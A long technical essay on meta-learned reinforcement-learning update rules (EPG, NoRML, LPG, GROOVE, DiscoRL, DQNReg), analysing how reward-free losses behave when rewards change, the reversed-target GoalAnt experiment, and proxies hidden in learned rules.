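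The learned loss did well when it received reward as an input. PPO agents mostly got stuck, while EPG agents tried one direction, got a negative return if it was wrong, and turned around. On DirectionalHalfCheetah, EPG reached about the same high return after 8,000 steps as MAML and RL², the two methods that meta-learn a policy, though RL² got there almost at once. EPG ants also did well, even when they weren't returned to the start after each episode. In that setting they learned to reach the target repeatedly, whereas PPO ants tend to get stuck in positions they can't escape.

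These results are for losses that take the reward as input. The well-known GoalAnt test, in which ants had to walk to targets on the opposite side from those in training, also used such a loss.

### Where the reward went

The longer version of *Evolved Policy Gradients* attributes the loss's ability to work without reward to its "internalization of the reward structures it has previously encountered" in training. The team considers this a step toward agents that learn from intrinsic motivation, and thinks such an ability is probably necessary for real intelligence. They say the loss couldn't fully internalise the rewards in DirectionalHopper because observations alone don't reveal them.

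This fits the table well. For the hopper and the walker, the reward is the same for every robot in the family, so the loss can encode it as a fixed assumption. In the usual version of the hopper simulation, the observation includes forward speed, so a loss could compute something close to the reward from its inputs. For the reacher and the arm, the reward depends on a target, but the observation includes the target, so the loss only has to encode the assumption that being close to it is good.

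The NeurIPS reviewers were less impressed that the agent needs no reward at test time. One wrote that the method might amount to reusing a pretrained module that encodes the reward, which would explain why the agent can do without it, and questioned whether such a module deserves the name "loss function". The name hardly matters for what happens when the reward changes, because in these runs information about what is worth doing could come only from $\phi$ and the observations.

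The evidence that the network has "internalised" the reward is that agents trained with its loss earn a lot of reward on familiar tasks. This doesn't show that the network holds a copy of the reward function. Many losses could produce the same result, including some that encourage early wobbling because wobbling robots learn to hop sooner. This is what one would expect on the chisel view.

### What happens when only the reward changes

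Suppose two environments differ only in their reward functions, $R$ and $R'$. The agent's possible observations and actions, the physics, the starting positions and the conditions for ending an episode are the same in both. We train an agent in each with the same frozen reward-free loss.

Both agents start with random weights drawn from the same distribution. Suppose their weights still have the same distribution after $k$ updates. Then the agents act in the same way and the environments respond in the same way, so the observations, actions and end-of-episode flags that reach the loss, $D_k$, also have the same distribution for both. The update $U_\phi(\theta_k, D_k)$ depends on nothing else, so the weights have the same distribution after update $k+1$ and, by induction, after all $N$ updates. If both runs use the same random numbers, the two trained agents have identical weights.

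The reward has no influence on the trained agent at all. It only decides how well that agent scores. If the second environment reverses the reward, so that $R' = -R$, then

$$J_{R'}(\theta_N) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t R'(s_t, a_t)\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right] = -J_R(\theta_N)$$

A loss that trains hoppers to a return of 2,000 for going forward produces hoppers with a return of −2,000 when the goal is to go backward. A hopper that fell over immediately would do much better, with a return near zero. A loss that was more effective at training forward movement would produce an even lower return on the backward task.

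Smaller changes to the reward do proportionate damage. Suppose the reward is distance minus energy, and a loss trains a robot to cover 100 metres using 40 units of energy, for a reward of 60. A slower gait would cover 60 metres using 10 units, for a reward of 50. If a new owner with a poor battery triples the weight on energy, the fast gait's reward falls to 100 − 120 = −20 and the slow gait's to 60 − 30 = 30. PPO uses the new reward, so it would be pushed towards the slow gait, whereas the reward-free loss would train the fast one again.

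This is goal divergence by construction. The agent is as competent as before, but at something the new reward penalises. More training doesn't help, because the loss keeps improving the agent at the same thing. This failure may not meet Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, though, because a hopper that has only practised going forward may well be unable to hop backward.

This also differs from the failure in Hubinger and colleagues' maze, where an agent learns the wrong goal from ambiguous training and goes for red objects because red and doors had always coincided. A reward-free loss could match the training reward perfectly and still fail here, because the owner's wishes changed and the loss has no input that would reflect the change. Arguably, it still serves its original objective, which is now out of date.

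A change in reward can still affect EPG's loss if it also changes the loss's inputs. If the new reward comes with a new rule for ending episodes, for example, the end-of-episode flag will differ. If a Fetch owner moves the target, the observation changes and the arm learns to reach for the new place. But if the owner wants the arm to keep away from that place, perhaps because there's a vase on it, the observation contains the same coordinates as it would for reaching, and the loss trains the arm to reach for the vase. Even when the inputs do change, nothing guarantees the right response, because the outer loop never scored the loss on tasks of that sort.

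The argument covers any update rule that gets no reward, whether or not the rule is a loss. In Hebbian learning, for instance, each connection in a network changes according to the activity of the neurons at its two ends, and researchers have used an outer loop to learn the coefficients of such a rule. If no reward enters the network, a Hebbian rule would also produce the same agent under opposite rewards.

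*Evolved Policy Gradients* reports no test of a reward-free loss on a changed reward. Its reward-free tests varied bodies, physics and visible targets, and wherever the reward changed invisibly, the team gave the loss the reward as an input. Kirsch and colleagues didn't run the experiment either. They removed some inputs from their own learned objective, but kept the reward and the agent's action because they expected removing either to be "disastrous for generalization to any other environment (or reward function)". The experiment would still take little compute, and would mainly check that no reward leaks into the inputs. If none does, the result must match the derivation.

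### When the reward can't be measured

The obvious reply is that EPG wasn't designed for the task it's being criticised on. It was meant for a robot that trains in simulation, where the reward is easy to compute, and then works in the real world, where the reward is hard to measure. PPO can't run there, so the fair comparison is with a robot that doesn't adapt.

*NoRML* (Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2019) gives the best version of this case. It considers a robot that has learned to walk in a laboratory, where a tracking system measures how far it goes. Outside the laboratory, a motor fails or a sensor drifts, and there is no tracking system. The robot's aim is the same, and it can detect the change from its own movements, because the same action now leads to a different next state. Similarly, a person who steps onto sand adjusts their walk without receiving a reward.

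Their method starts from meta-learned weights, as MAML does, and replaces the advantage in the policy gradient with a learned function $A_\psi$ of the current state, the action and the next state:

$$\theta_i = \theta + \Delta + \alpha \sum_{(s,\,a,\,s') \in D_i} A_\psi(s, a, s')\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. The offset $\Delta$ shifts the weights by the same amount for every task, so the robot can explore with one set of weights and adapt from another. The sum runs over the state transitions $D_i$ from task $i$, which contain no rewards. The outer loop uses the true reward to tune $\theta$, $\Delta$ and $\psi$ together. Yang and colleagues tested this on a point that moves in the wrong direction, a pole-balancing cart with a biased sensor and a simulated cheetah with crossed wires. The method adapted from a single trial and did better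 than MAML when the dynamics changed. Yang and colleagues point out that the learned function's output can be very different from a real advantage, and the function works because it pushes the weights in a useful direction.

The reply holds in this setting, where the reward is fixed and the derivation about changed rewards doesn't apply. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a later edition of the survey by Beck and colleagues, explicitly states the assumption that only the dynamics vary across tasks when methods adapt without reward. More recently, *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on NoRML's learned advantage and also keeps rewards out of the inner loop's data.

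How far a reward-free loss can be relied on depends on whether customers' wishes are fixed. The tutorial by Beck and colleagues uses a robot chef to illustrate both cases. In one version, the reward is the same everywhere, but only the laboratory has the sensors to measure it. In the other, each customer wants something different, and the company doesn't know their preferences during meta-training. Researchers have handled this second problem by inventing a varied set of rewards for the outer loop and letting the inner loop read the customer's actual reward. A real robot chef would probably face both problems at once. If it learned from a reward-free loss, it would cook the same dinner for a vegetarian and for the family next door, unless something in the kitchen indicated that their preferences differed.

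I think the most serious difficulty is that the agent lacks the reward sensor that would show the loss going wrong. A reward-free loss is attractive because it needs no such sensor. But if a customer's wishes differ from the laboratory's, or if something that correlated with reward in the laboratory no longer does in the customer's house, the agent's return falls and no one measures the fall. With PPO, a bad run at least shows up in the rewards it trains on. EPG's experiments can't settle how often this would happen, since they took place entirely in simulation, and one of the NeurIPS reviewers considered the tasks too simple to show that the approach would carry over to real robots.

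A small amount of reward does much to fix this. In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, the outer loop used detailed, step-by-step rewards, but at test time the learned components received only an occasional signal that the agent had succeeded. With adaptation phases of 4,000 steps, PPO agents trained this way succeeded more often on variations of familiar tasks than PPO agents given detailed hand-designed rewards. A success signal is much easier to provide in a real house than a tracking system. With this signal, the derivation also no longer holds, because an agent that does the wrong thing stops getting the signal, which changes the rule's input. Whether the rule then responds sensibly depends on what the outer loop has selected it to do when the signal is absent.

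## The reversed-target test: which learner kept walking the wrong way

A learner can receive the current reward and still respond badly to it. The best-known evidence is an experiment in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, which compared three meta-learning methods on a robot whose target had moved to the opposite side. Robots trained with the learned loss learned to reach the new target, while those trained with RL² and MAML, which meta-learn a policy, walked away from it.

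### The ant and its target

For this experiment the team drew every GoalAnt target in meta-training from the positive x-axis, to the ant's right, and then tested with targets on the negative x-axis, to its left. The reward is the ant's velocity towards the target:

$$r_t = v_t \cdot u_t$$

Here $v_t$ is the ant's velocity and $u_t$ is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the ant to the target. At each step, the ant earns 1 for walking straight at the target with speed 1, 0 for standing still, and −1 for walking directly away at that speed. When the target moves to the opposite side, the arrow flips, so near the starting point every movement earns the negative of what it earned before.

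The ant's body is roughly the same on all sides, so walking left takes the same skills as walking right. A learner that fails here can probably still walk, but it did not change direction when the reward changed sign.

Each method adapts to a new target using about 8,000 steps of experience. EPG trains a new ant from random weights, RL² adapts only through its memory, and MAML takes policy-gradient updates from its learned starting point.

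### What happened on each side

With targets on the right, all three did well. RL² solved the task very quickly, as expected from a network that already contains a walking policy. EPG ants started from scratch and matched RL²'s final performance after 8,192 steps. MAML reached about the same level after a single update.

With targets on the left, the RL² ant still walked right, though more slowly than before. After one update, the MAML ant also walked right, about as fast as it had when the targets were on the right. After ten updates, MAML's returns improved, but it learned far more slowly than EPG, whose ants quickly learned to reach the targets on the left.

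| Learner | What it keeps from meta-training | Targets on the right | Targets on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | The loss | Matches RL² after 8,192 steps, from random weights | Learns quickly to reach them |
| RL² | All the policy's weights | Succeeds almost at once | Walks right, more slowly |
| MAML, one update | The starting weights | About the same final performance | Walks right, at a similar speed |
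| MAML, ten updates | The starting weights | Not reported | Improves, much more slowly than EPG |

The ten updates used about 80,000 steps, roughly ten times as many as an EPG ant used. The longer version of *Evolved Policy Gradients* reports that MAML overtook RL² with these extra updates, while the conference version reports only that MAML made progress and RL² didn't. Neither version reports that the MAML ant turned round, and its returns would also have improved if it had only walked away from the target more slowly.

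PPO has no meta-training, so the team assumed it would perform the same in both directions and referred readers to its ordinary GoalAnt curve, where EPG clearly beats PPO.

OpenAI's public summary calls the EPG result surprising and reports that RL² "just kept walking to the right", but it omits RL²'s drop in speed and doesn't mention MAML. Someone who reads only this summary could conclude, contrary to what the team found, that the unfamiliar reward had no effect on RL².

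### What the loss was told

The meaning of the experiment depends on whether the loss received the target's position or only a reward, and the longer version of *Evolved Policy Gradients* describes it both ways. In the section on exploration, the team wrote that they added the goal location to the loss's inputs. In the appendix on the environments, they wrote that they fed in the velocity towards the target as a reward, and that the target location was not observed.

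The second description is almost certainly correct. The conference version lacks the sentence about the goal location, and it groups GoalAnt with the experiments in which the agent needs some signal to identify its task, which is why the loss takes the reward as an input. GoalAnt also shares a figure with Fetch, the robot arm, and the caption marks only Fetch as having no reward.

The README for *Code for the paper "Evolved Policy Gradients"*, by Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018), explains how to launch a run and load a saved loss, but doesn't mention GoalAnt, RL² or MAML. Being certain would require checking which inputs the code for the ant experiment passes to the loss.

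The two descriptions may also be closer than they look. Suppose the loss takes the ant's velocity as an input, as is usual for this simulated robot. If the ant drifts in the positive x direction at speed 1 and earns −1, then drifts along the y-axis at speed 1 and earns 0, the only direction that fits both rewards is $u = (-1, 0)$, so the target is to the left. Rewards and velocities could therefore be enough to determine the target's direction, though not its distance.

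On either description, the loss had an input that changed when the target moved. Without that input, it would have trained the ant to walk right whichever side the target was on. So GoalAnt is not evidence that reward-free losses transfer to new goals. Citing EPG for both "needs no reward" and "generalises to reversed targets" combines results from two different kinds of loss.

The comparison with RL² is fair only if EPG's loss received the reward and not the target's location. If the loss received the location, EPG's ants were given what RL² had to infer. If it received the reward, both learners had the same information about where the target was, and only EPG used it well.

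### Why RL² got the reward and ignored it

An RL² network could always walk right, or it could walk right and turn round if the reward is negative. Over 100 steps at speed 1, both policies earn 100 on every task with a target on the right, because an ant walking right never gets a negative reward there. With the target on the left, the first policy earns −100. If the second walks the wrong way for five steps and then takes five more to turn, earning nothing while it does, it finishes with −5 + 0 + 90 = 85.

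The outer loop scored only tasks with targets on the right, so its scores gave the second behaviour no advantage. If anything, they would have favoured the first, which is simpler and never produces an accidental turn.

RL² can learn to use the reward, as its almost immediate success on DirectionalHalfCheetah showed. It learned to respond to the reward's sign there because the sign mattered during meta-training. It didn't learn to do so on the ant, where the sign never varied for a competent agent.

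The team reads RL²'s lower speed as a sign that it "notices a deviation from the expected reward signal". That's plausible, but a stream of negative rewards is also an input the network had hardly met once it could walk, and unfamiliar inputs can make a gait clumsy without containing any useful correction. (Whether this walk to the right counts as pursuing a goal is a separate matter, and depends on tests described later.)

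None of this explains why EPG passed. A learned loss could also ignore the reward and reinforce any movement to the right, and it would still train ants well if all the targets were on the positive x-axis. The outer loop would not have penalized that loss any more than it penalized the RL² network that kept walking the wrong way.

OpenAI's summary suggests one possible explanation. It describes the meta-training targets as spread over the right half of the arena, not along a single axis. If so, the direction varied from task to task, and the loss had to use the reward to find it. But RL² would also have needed the reward to tell a target ahead on the right from one behind on the right, and it still failed on targets on the left.

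A likelier explanation is that the reward is the easiest input for a loss to use. A new ant hasn't learned which leg movements carry it anywhere. The reward measures its progress directly at each step, whereas a loss that ignored the reward would have to detect rightward movement from the observations. The outer loop also began with PPO's loss blended in, so the first useful ants learned from rewards. Nobody has shown which of these mattered, and the team examined how strongly the loss depends on each input only for the losses that receive no reward.

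### A separate rule or a fresh start?

The team credits the result to decoupling the policy from the learning algorithm, and Oh and colleagues make the same argument for transfer. But EPG's ants also started with random weights, unlike the others, so they had not already learned to walk to the right.

MAML helps to separate the two. Its policy gradient has nothing to do with ants, so it's about as separate from the policy as a rule can be. If the target moves to the opposite side and the ant's first batch of experience is unchanged, the update reverses, as PPO's would:

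$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha g \quad \text{becomes} \quad \theta' = \theta_0 - \alpha g$$

where $\theta_0$ is the learned starting point, $g$ is the gradient on the familiar side and $\alpha$ is the step size. The MAML ant nevertheless walked right at about the same speed in both cases. Since the two updates pushed in nearly opposite directions, most of the walking must already have been in $\theta_0$. The rule gave the right correction, but it was too small to undo the habit.

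A toy version shows how much a habit can slow a perfectly good rule. A robot goes right with probability $p$ and left otherwise, and it now earns 1 for left and −1 for right. Let $w$ be the number that sets its preference, with $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w})$. The expected return is $J = 1 - 2p$, and the policy gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{dw} = -2p(1-p)$$

The gradient is always negative, so training pushes the robot towards the left. But the gradient is weak when $p$ is near 1, because a robot that almost never goes left almost never finds out that left is rewarded. With a step size of 1, a robot that starts undecided ($w = 0$) goes left 94% of the time after ten updates. Under the same rule and reward, a robot that starts with a strong habit ($w = 3$, going right 95% of the time) still goes right 95% of the time after one update and 82% of the time after ten.

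This looks a lot like MAML's result, with almost no change after one update and slow progress after ten. So a fresh start could account for much of the gap between MAML and EPG even if EPG's loss were no better than a policy gradient.

Starting from random weights may also help EPG's learned loss by introducing the new task gradually. An ant with random weights moves erratically, and its velocity towards the target stays near zero whichever side the target is on. At first, then, the loss receives rewards much like those of meta-training, and only the movements they go with have changed. An RL² ant sets off at full speed in the wrong direction and immediately receives large negative rewards.

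However, EPG's loss can correct wrong habits acquired during a run as well as guide an untrained ant. In ordinary GoalAnt runs, where targets may lie in any direction, individual ants often picked up speed in the wrong direction first. The loss then produced a strong corrective update, and the ant turned and picked up speed in the right direction. But the ants had only recently acquired these habits, and the outer loop had selected this loss on tasks that required such reversals.

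The two explanations can't be fully separated for RL², because its learning procedure and its habits are in the same weights, and randomising the habits would destroy the procedure. A hand-written rule or a learned loss is separate from the weights it trains, so designers can choose the starting weights freely and the question has a definite answer.

The team came close to testing this with a variant called EPG+I, in which the outer loop evolved the starting weights together with the loss. On the ordinary GoalAnt task this made little difference, which makes sense because no single habit helps when the target may be anywhere. Storing "walk right" in the starting weights would help a lot when targets appear only on the right, but the paper reports no reversed-side result for EPG+I.

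### How far a mirror image goes

The experiment covers one robot and one change. The team claims only "rudimentary generalization properties" and says the loss would be unlikely to work on Space Invaders. They say a loss can handle "one small family of tasks" at a time, and their example is "getting an ant to walk left and right". By that description, the reversed target is the other half of the family on which they evolved the loss, rather than a new family.

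Reviewers for NeurIPS 2018 saw the same limit. One described moving the target to a novel angle as a small distributional shift. Another asked where EPG starts to fail and noted that the ant experiment doesn't show this. A third asked for more work on whether the loss generalises across domains.

Reversing the target is also an unusually easy change for a loss that takes the reward as input. The rewards stay the same size and only the rewarded direction changes, so a loss that reinforces whatever is rewarded will pass. If that loss had only learned to follow a dense velocity signal, it would fail when the reward came only on reaching the target. It might also do much worse if the rewards were ten times larger, although the team normalised each ant's rewards by their running average and spread, which would hide a change of scale.

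The curves in the conference version average 20 test-time training runs, so they show how much trained ants differ but not how often a new search would find a loss that transfers. If nothing in the outer loop favored a reward-following loss over one that strengthens rightward movement, another search might produce the second kind. Finding out would require several independent searches.

Some of the missing experiments would need little compute because they reuse a frozen loss. The simplest would take ants that already walk right, train them on left-hand targets with the frozen EPG loss, and compare them with ants trained the same way by PPO. If the EPG ants learned to walk left about as quickly as fresh ants do, the loss would deserve most of the credit, but if they kept walking right, the credit would go to the random start. Another experiment would put the target on the left and feed the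 loss the rewards for a target on the right. A loss that follows the reward would then train ants to walk right, so an ant that still walked left would have to be getting information about the target from somewhere else. Moving the target in steps from the edge of the training range to the opposite side of the arena would answer the reviewer's question about where the loss breaks down.

The other experiments need a new outer loop. Evolving EPG+I on right-hand targets and testing it on left-hand ones would show whether a learned loss can overcome a habit the outer loop created. For RL², the useful control is to meta-train on targets over three quarters of the circle and test on the remaining quarter. If RL² succeeded there, its failure in the original experiment would come mostly from a training set where using the reward never helped, and the reversed-target result would be weaker evidence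 for separating rule and policy than it appears.

These searches take much more computation. One epoch of evolving a GoalAnt loss uses 256 workers with 16,384 steps each, or about 4.2 million simulated steps, and the full search takes thousands of epochs. Training a single test ant takes at most 16,384 steps. The code is publicly available, but its README marks it as an archive with no updates expected, and Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists the last change as November 2018.

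## Update rules that read only reward and the agent's outputs: from LPG to DiscoRL

The loss that trained the ants took in the ant's observations and actions as well as the reward, so it could have learned facts about ants. In 2020, Oh and colleagues prevented this with Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), a rule that receives the reward and almost nothing else about the world. Its successors have moved from toy tasks to some of the hardest games in the field.

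### What LPG takes in and puts out

In each state, an LPG agent outputs an ordinary policy and a prediction vector $y_\theta(s)$, a list of 30 numbers that add up to 1. A hand-written method would use a second output like this to estimate the agent's return. In LPG, the vector has no predefined meaning, and the outer loop discovers what is useful to predict.

At each step the rule receives six things:

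$$x_t = \left[\, r_t,\; d_t,\; \gamma,\; \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),\; y_\theta(s_t),\; y_\theta(s_{t+1}) \,\right]$$

These are the reward, a flag that marks the end of an episode, the discount factor, the probability the agent gave to the action it took, and the agent's predictions for the current state and the next one. The rule is a recurrent network that reads 20 steps of experience backwards, so its output for each step can depend on what happened afterwards. For every step it puts out two targets, a number $\hat{\pi}$ and a vector $\hat{y}$, and the agent's weights move in the direction

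$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \hat{\pi} \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left( y_\theta(s) \,\|\, \hat{y} \right) \right]$$

The first term is the policy gradient with $\hat{\pi}$ in place of the return. A positive $\hat{\pi}$ makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The second term pulls the agent's prediction towards $\hat{y}$ with strength $\alpha_y$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two probability distributions are.

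The predictions affect behaviour only if the rule learns to use them when it computes $\hat{\pi}$. Using them helps because most training episodes lasted between 20 and 2,000 steps, and the rule processes only 20 steps at a time. If an action at step 5 leads to a reward at step 45, no 20-step window contains both, so the rule has to use the predictions to link them. States just before the reward acquire a distinctive prediction, then the states before those do, and so on. This is called bootstrapping, and temporal-difference learning does the same with its estimate $V(s)$.

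Oh and colleagues found that the outer loop had discovered something like a value estimate. A small network could recover the true values of gridworld states from the agent's predictions almost as accurately as a standard method could estimate them. It could also recover the values for shorter horizons, which a single value estimate doesn't contain. When they gave agents an ordinary, hand-written value estimate and learned only the policy part of the rule, the agents did much worse on the training tasks.

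LPG's outer loop maximised return plus a bonus for policies and predictions that stay somewhat random, minus a penalty on large targets. Meta-training was very unstable without these extra terms. If agents trained with LPG never fully commit to one action, the bonus may be the reason.

### A rule that can't learn which way is north

Go back to the training mazes that all have their exit in the north, and suppose that every test maze is a mirror image with the exit in the south. Take an agent that stores a separate entry for each position and action, with starting values drawn in the same way for all of them. For this agent, the mirrored maze is the same learning problem with the labels changed. Every stretch of experience in one maze has an equally probable twin in the other, with the same rewards, flags and probabilities. LPG computes the same targets for both, and the trained agents earn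 the same on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ J_{\text{south}}(\theta_N) \right] = \mathbb{E}\left[ J_{\text{north}}(\theta_N) \right]$$

This is the opposite of reward-free losses, where the reward can change without affecting the trained agent. It also means that we would learn very little about a rule like LPG from the reversed-target experiment, because the rule is guaranteed to pass if the ant's body and starting weights are as symmetrical as the maze.

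Because the rule doesn't take observations or actions as input, it can't overfit to particular places, images or moves. Oh and colleagues also cleared the rule's memory at the end of every episode. This improved transfer in their preliminary experiments, which they attribute to making it harder for the rule to exploit patterns specific to one environment.

An update rule that never sees observations still receives rewards, timing and episode endings, and it could pick up a bias from patterns in them. Every reward in LPG's training tasks is 1 or −1. The paper's appendix also lists ten gridworlds and, for each kind of object, the probability that picking it up ends the episode. In six of the ten, objects worth −1 are more likely to end the episode than objects worth 1, and in none are they less likely to. A rule that treated endings as slightly bad, beyond the future reward they cut off, would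 have lost little in those gridworlds. The same bias would be a handicap in a task like MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a car loses a point at every step until it gets up a hill, so the aim is to end the episode. Nobody has reported that LPG has this bias, and a mild one might not matter, since the rule still receives the reward.

### From gridworlds to Atari

Oh and colleagues meta-trained LPG on 15 toy tasks, with 960 agents learning in parallel for about ten billion steps in total. Most of these agents used lookup tables instead of neural networks. The team then froze the rule and used it to train neural networks to play 57 Atari games from images.

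The agents scored above human level on 14 games, and the team reports that no earlier learned rule had made such a jump. LPG had beaten A2C (advantage actor-critic), a hand-designed relative of PPO, on most of the toy tasks, but it trailed A2C on Atari overall. It did better than A2C on a few Atari games, such as Tutankham. It learned slowly on Breakout, and on Yars' Revenge it settled early on a mediocre policy. The learning curve doesn't show whether those agents had stopped improving altogether or had become good at a minor way of scoring.

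The team picked the version of the rule, and the settings used with it, by performance on Breakout and Boxing, then reported results on all 57 Atari games, including these two. They also subtracted a learned baseline from $\hat{\pi}$ because it helped slightly on Atari. The Atari games therefore weren't entirely held out, but the leak is small, since choosing among a few candidates on two games gives little information about the other 55. Someone still has to choose a learning rate for a new environment, as with PPO.

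### Which training tasks make a rule general

Five of the 15 toy tasks were "delayed chains". The agent chooses between two actions at the first step, passes through a fixed number of states (at most 50), and then receives a reward of 1 or −1 depending on that first choice. Some versions also give meaningless rewards along the way. Adding chains to the training set significantly improved LPG's performance on Atari. A likely reason is that in any chain longer than 20 steps, the choice and its consequence fall into different segments of experience. A rule that hasn't learned to bootstrap can't solve such a chain.

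Oh and colleagues concluded that both the number and kind of training tasks matter, but they compared only three training sets, in which number and kind changed together. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) separated the two effects in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*. They meta-trained LPG on random samples of gridworlds, varying the number in each sample, and tested it on Min-Atar, a simplified set of Atari games. Larger samples gave higher returns. Meta-training on five gridworlds that Oh and colleagues had designed by hand worked better than meta-training on 64 random ones.

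Their own method, GROOVE, finds useful tasks automatically. It trains two agents on each gridworld, one with the learned rule and one with A2C, and computes

$$\text{regret}(\phi, \mathcal{M}) = J_{\mathcal{M}}(\text{A2C}) - J_{\mathcal{M}}(\phi)$$

where $J_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the return that the trained agent earns on task $\mathcal{M}$. If the A2C agent ends up earning 0.9 and the other 0.3, the regret is 0.6 and the task comes back often in meta-training. If a maze has no reachable exit, both agents earn nothing, the regret is 0 and the task drops out. Surprisingly, measuring regret against a perfect policy worked less well than measuring it against A2C. Jackson and colleagues suspect that a perfect opponent singles out tasks that are artificially hard for any learner.

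GROOVE and LPG have the same inputs and architecture, and both score rules in the outer loop by their agents' returns. They differ only in how they choose training tasks. GROOVE beat LPG on 39 Atari games, lost on 17, and tied on Montezuma's Revenge, though it remained behind the best hand-designed methods. On unseen gridworlds, LPG failed to reach 75% of A2C's return on nearly three times as many tasks as GROOVE did. So the outer objective and the inputs together don't determine how well a rule generalizes. GROOVE may also miss weaknesses that A2C and the learned rule share, because the regret is then small and the tasks that expose those weaknesses are rarely sampled again.

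A smaller experiment shows exactly what a narrow training set can leave out. Co-Reyes and colleagues ran their search for loss formulas from scratch on CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, and again on CartPole together with LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft. With both tasks, the search found the usual temporal-difference loss. With CartPole alone, it found

$$L = \left( Q(s_t, a_t) - \left( r_t + \max_a Q_{\text{targ}}(s_{t+1}, a) \right) \right)^2$$

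Here $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of its return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q_{\text{targ}}$ is a slightly older copy of $Q$. The formula is the standard one without the discount factor $\gamma$. Both searches reached the maximum score on their own training tasks.

The difference matters when an agent has to reach an exit. With a discount of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.95 five steps away and 0.61 fifty steps away, so the agent prefers the shorter route. Without the discount, both routes are worth 1 and the agent has no reason to hurry. Nothing in CartPole could lead the outer loop to select one version over the other. This is about the simplest example of a gap between the outer objective and the rule, and adding one more task closed it.

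### DiscoRL

Oh et al. (2025), in *Nature*, applied the lesson about training tasks at a much larger scale. As in LPG, agents make predictions with no assigned meaning alongside their policy, and a meta-network defines the loss by setting targets for both. Its weights start out random, so the first agents learn from an arbitrary rule. The outer loop improves the meta-network using meta-gradients from hundreds of agents learning in parallel.

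The main difference from LPG is that the training environments are full-sized benchmarks. The team meta-trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They meta-trained a second, Disco103, on those games plus ProcGen, a set of games with program-generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in 3D worlds.

Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, ahead of earlier hand-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the article. The score is an interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. Atari researchers usually scale scores so that random play counts as 0 and a human tester as 1. The score is not directly comparable to LPG's 14 games above human level, because LPG was meta-trained without any Atari games and Disco57 was meta-trained on all 57. Disco57's Atari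 score is therefore a result on its training distribution.

The evidence of transfer comes from tests of Disco57 on ProcGen and DMLab-30, and of both rules on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game with text graphics) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes). The team reports that across its benchmarks DiscoRL beats the state of the art or performs competitively, even in environments whose observations and actions look radically different from those in meta-training. That difference is less of a test than it seems, because the meta-network sees only the agent's outputs and the rewards. The agent's own network has to handle the new observations and actions, just as it would under PPO. It is harder for the rule to cope with new patterns of rewards and new learning dynamics. These do vary between Atari and NetHack, though all of the benchmarks reward progress through something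 that people designed to be played or solved.

DiscoRL's predictions also encode more than expected return, including large rewards a moderate time ahead and the policy's future entropy, meaning how undecided the agent will be between actions. Forecasting large rewards is close to what the outer loop was selecting for. Future entropy describes the learner, and the rule presumably uses it because it helped guide learning in meta-training, perhaps by indicating when to explore. If so, it may be a proxy, since agents could be undecided for different reasons on a task unlike those in training. The project's public summary doesn't report a test of this.

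### Formulas that people can read

Finding out what DiscoRL's rule responds to takes investigation, whereas a formula can be analyzed directly. For example, one of the formulas from Co-Reyes and colleagues' search has a bias that is easy to calculate.

Starting from DQN, the search produced a loss called DQNReg:

$$L = 0.1\, Q(s_t, a_t) + \delta^2, \qquad \delta = Q(s_t, a_t) - Y_t, \qquad Y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_a Q_{\text{targ}}(s_{t+1}, a)$$

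The second term is ordinary temporal-difference learning, and the first pushes every estimate down a little. On the Atari game RoadRunner, which was not used to select it, DQNReg scored 65,516 against 39,544 for DQN. It beat DQN, a refinement of DQN, and PPO on all four Atari games the team reported, although the baseline scores came from earlier papers, not new runs.

Now take an agent that stores a separate estimate for each state and action, and look for the $Q$ at which this loss is lowest:

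$$0.1 + 2\,(Q - Y) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = Y - 0.05 = (r - 0.05) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Ordinary temporal-difference learning would reach exactly the same result if the reward at every step were 0.05 lower, so DQNReg optimises a slightly different reward from the current one it takes as input.

In many tasks the extra penalty makes no difference, but it does in a room where standing still earns 0.03 per step and walking out of the door ends the episode with no reward. With a discount of 0.99, staying is worth 0.03/0.01 = 3. Under DQNReg the estimate is −0.02/0.01 = −2 for staying and −0.05 for leaving, so the agent leaves. If the rewards were rescaled so that each step earned 3, the agent would stay. The outer loop had selected DQNReg on three gridworld tasks of a kind that typically gives a reward of 1 for completing the task, where a penalty for taking longer is mostly harmless.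 A network's estimates influence each other, so the bias in a real agent will be less regular than in the table, but Co-Reyes and colleagues did find that DQNReg's estimates fall well below the true values and never converge to them.

So an update rule that reads reward can contain a proxy. This one is easy to correct by rescaling the reward because it is small and fixed. On the chisel view, which treats a loss as a tool for shaping the agent, it is unsurprising that a loss with inaccurate estimates can train better agents. DQNReg is another example.

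*Discovered Policy Optimisation*, by Lu and colleagues (2022), leaves much less room for such a bias. It computes advantages from rewards in the usual way and learns only a "drift" function, a penalty for moving the policy far from its current state. PPO's limit on the size of an update is a hand-written example. The penalty can never be negative, and at the current policy it and its gradient must be zero. The first step of each update therefore follows the advantage alone, and the learned penalty can only restrain later steps. Lu and colleagues studied the learned function and used what they found to write a short formula with a similar purpose.

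Two older rules are ML³, a loss learned by meta-gradients for simulated robots, and MetaGenRL, by Kirsch and colleagues. MetaGenRL learns how to update the policy but relies on a hand-designed value estimate.

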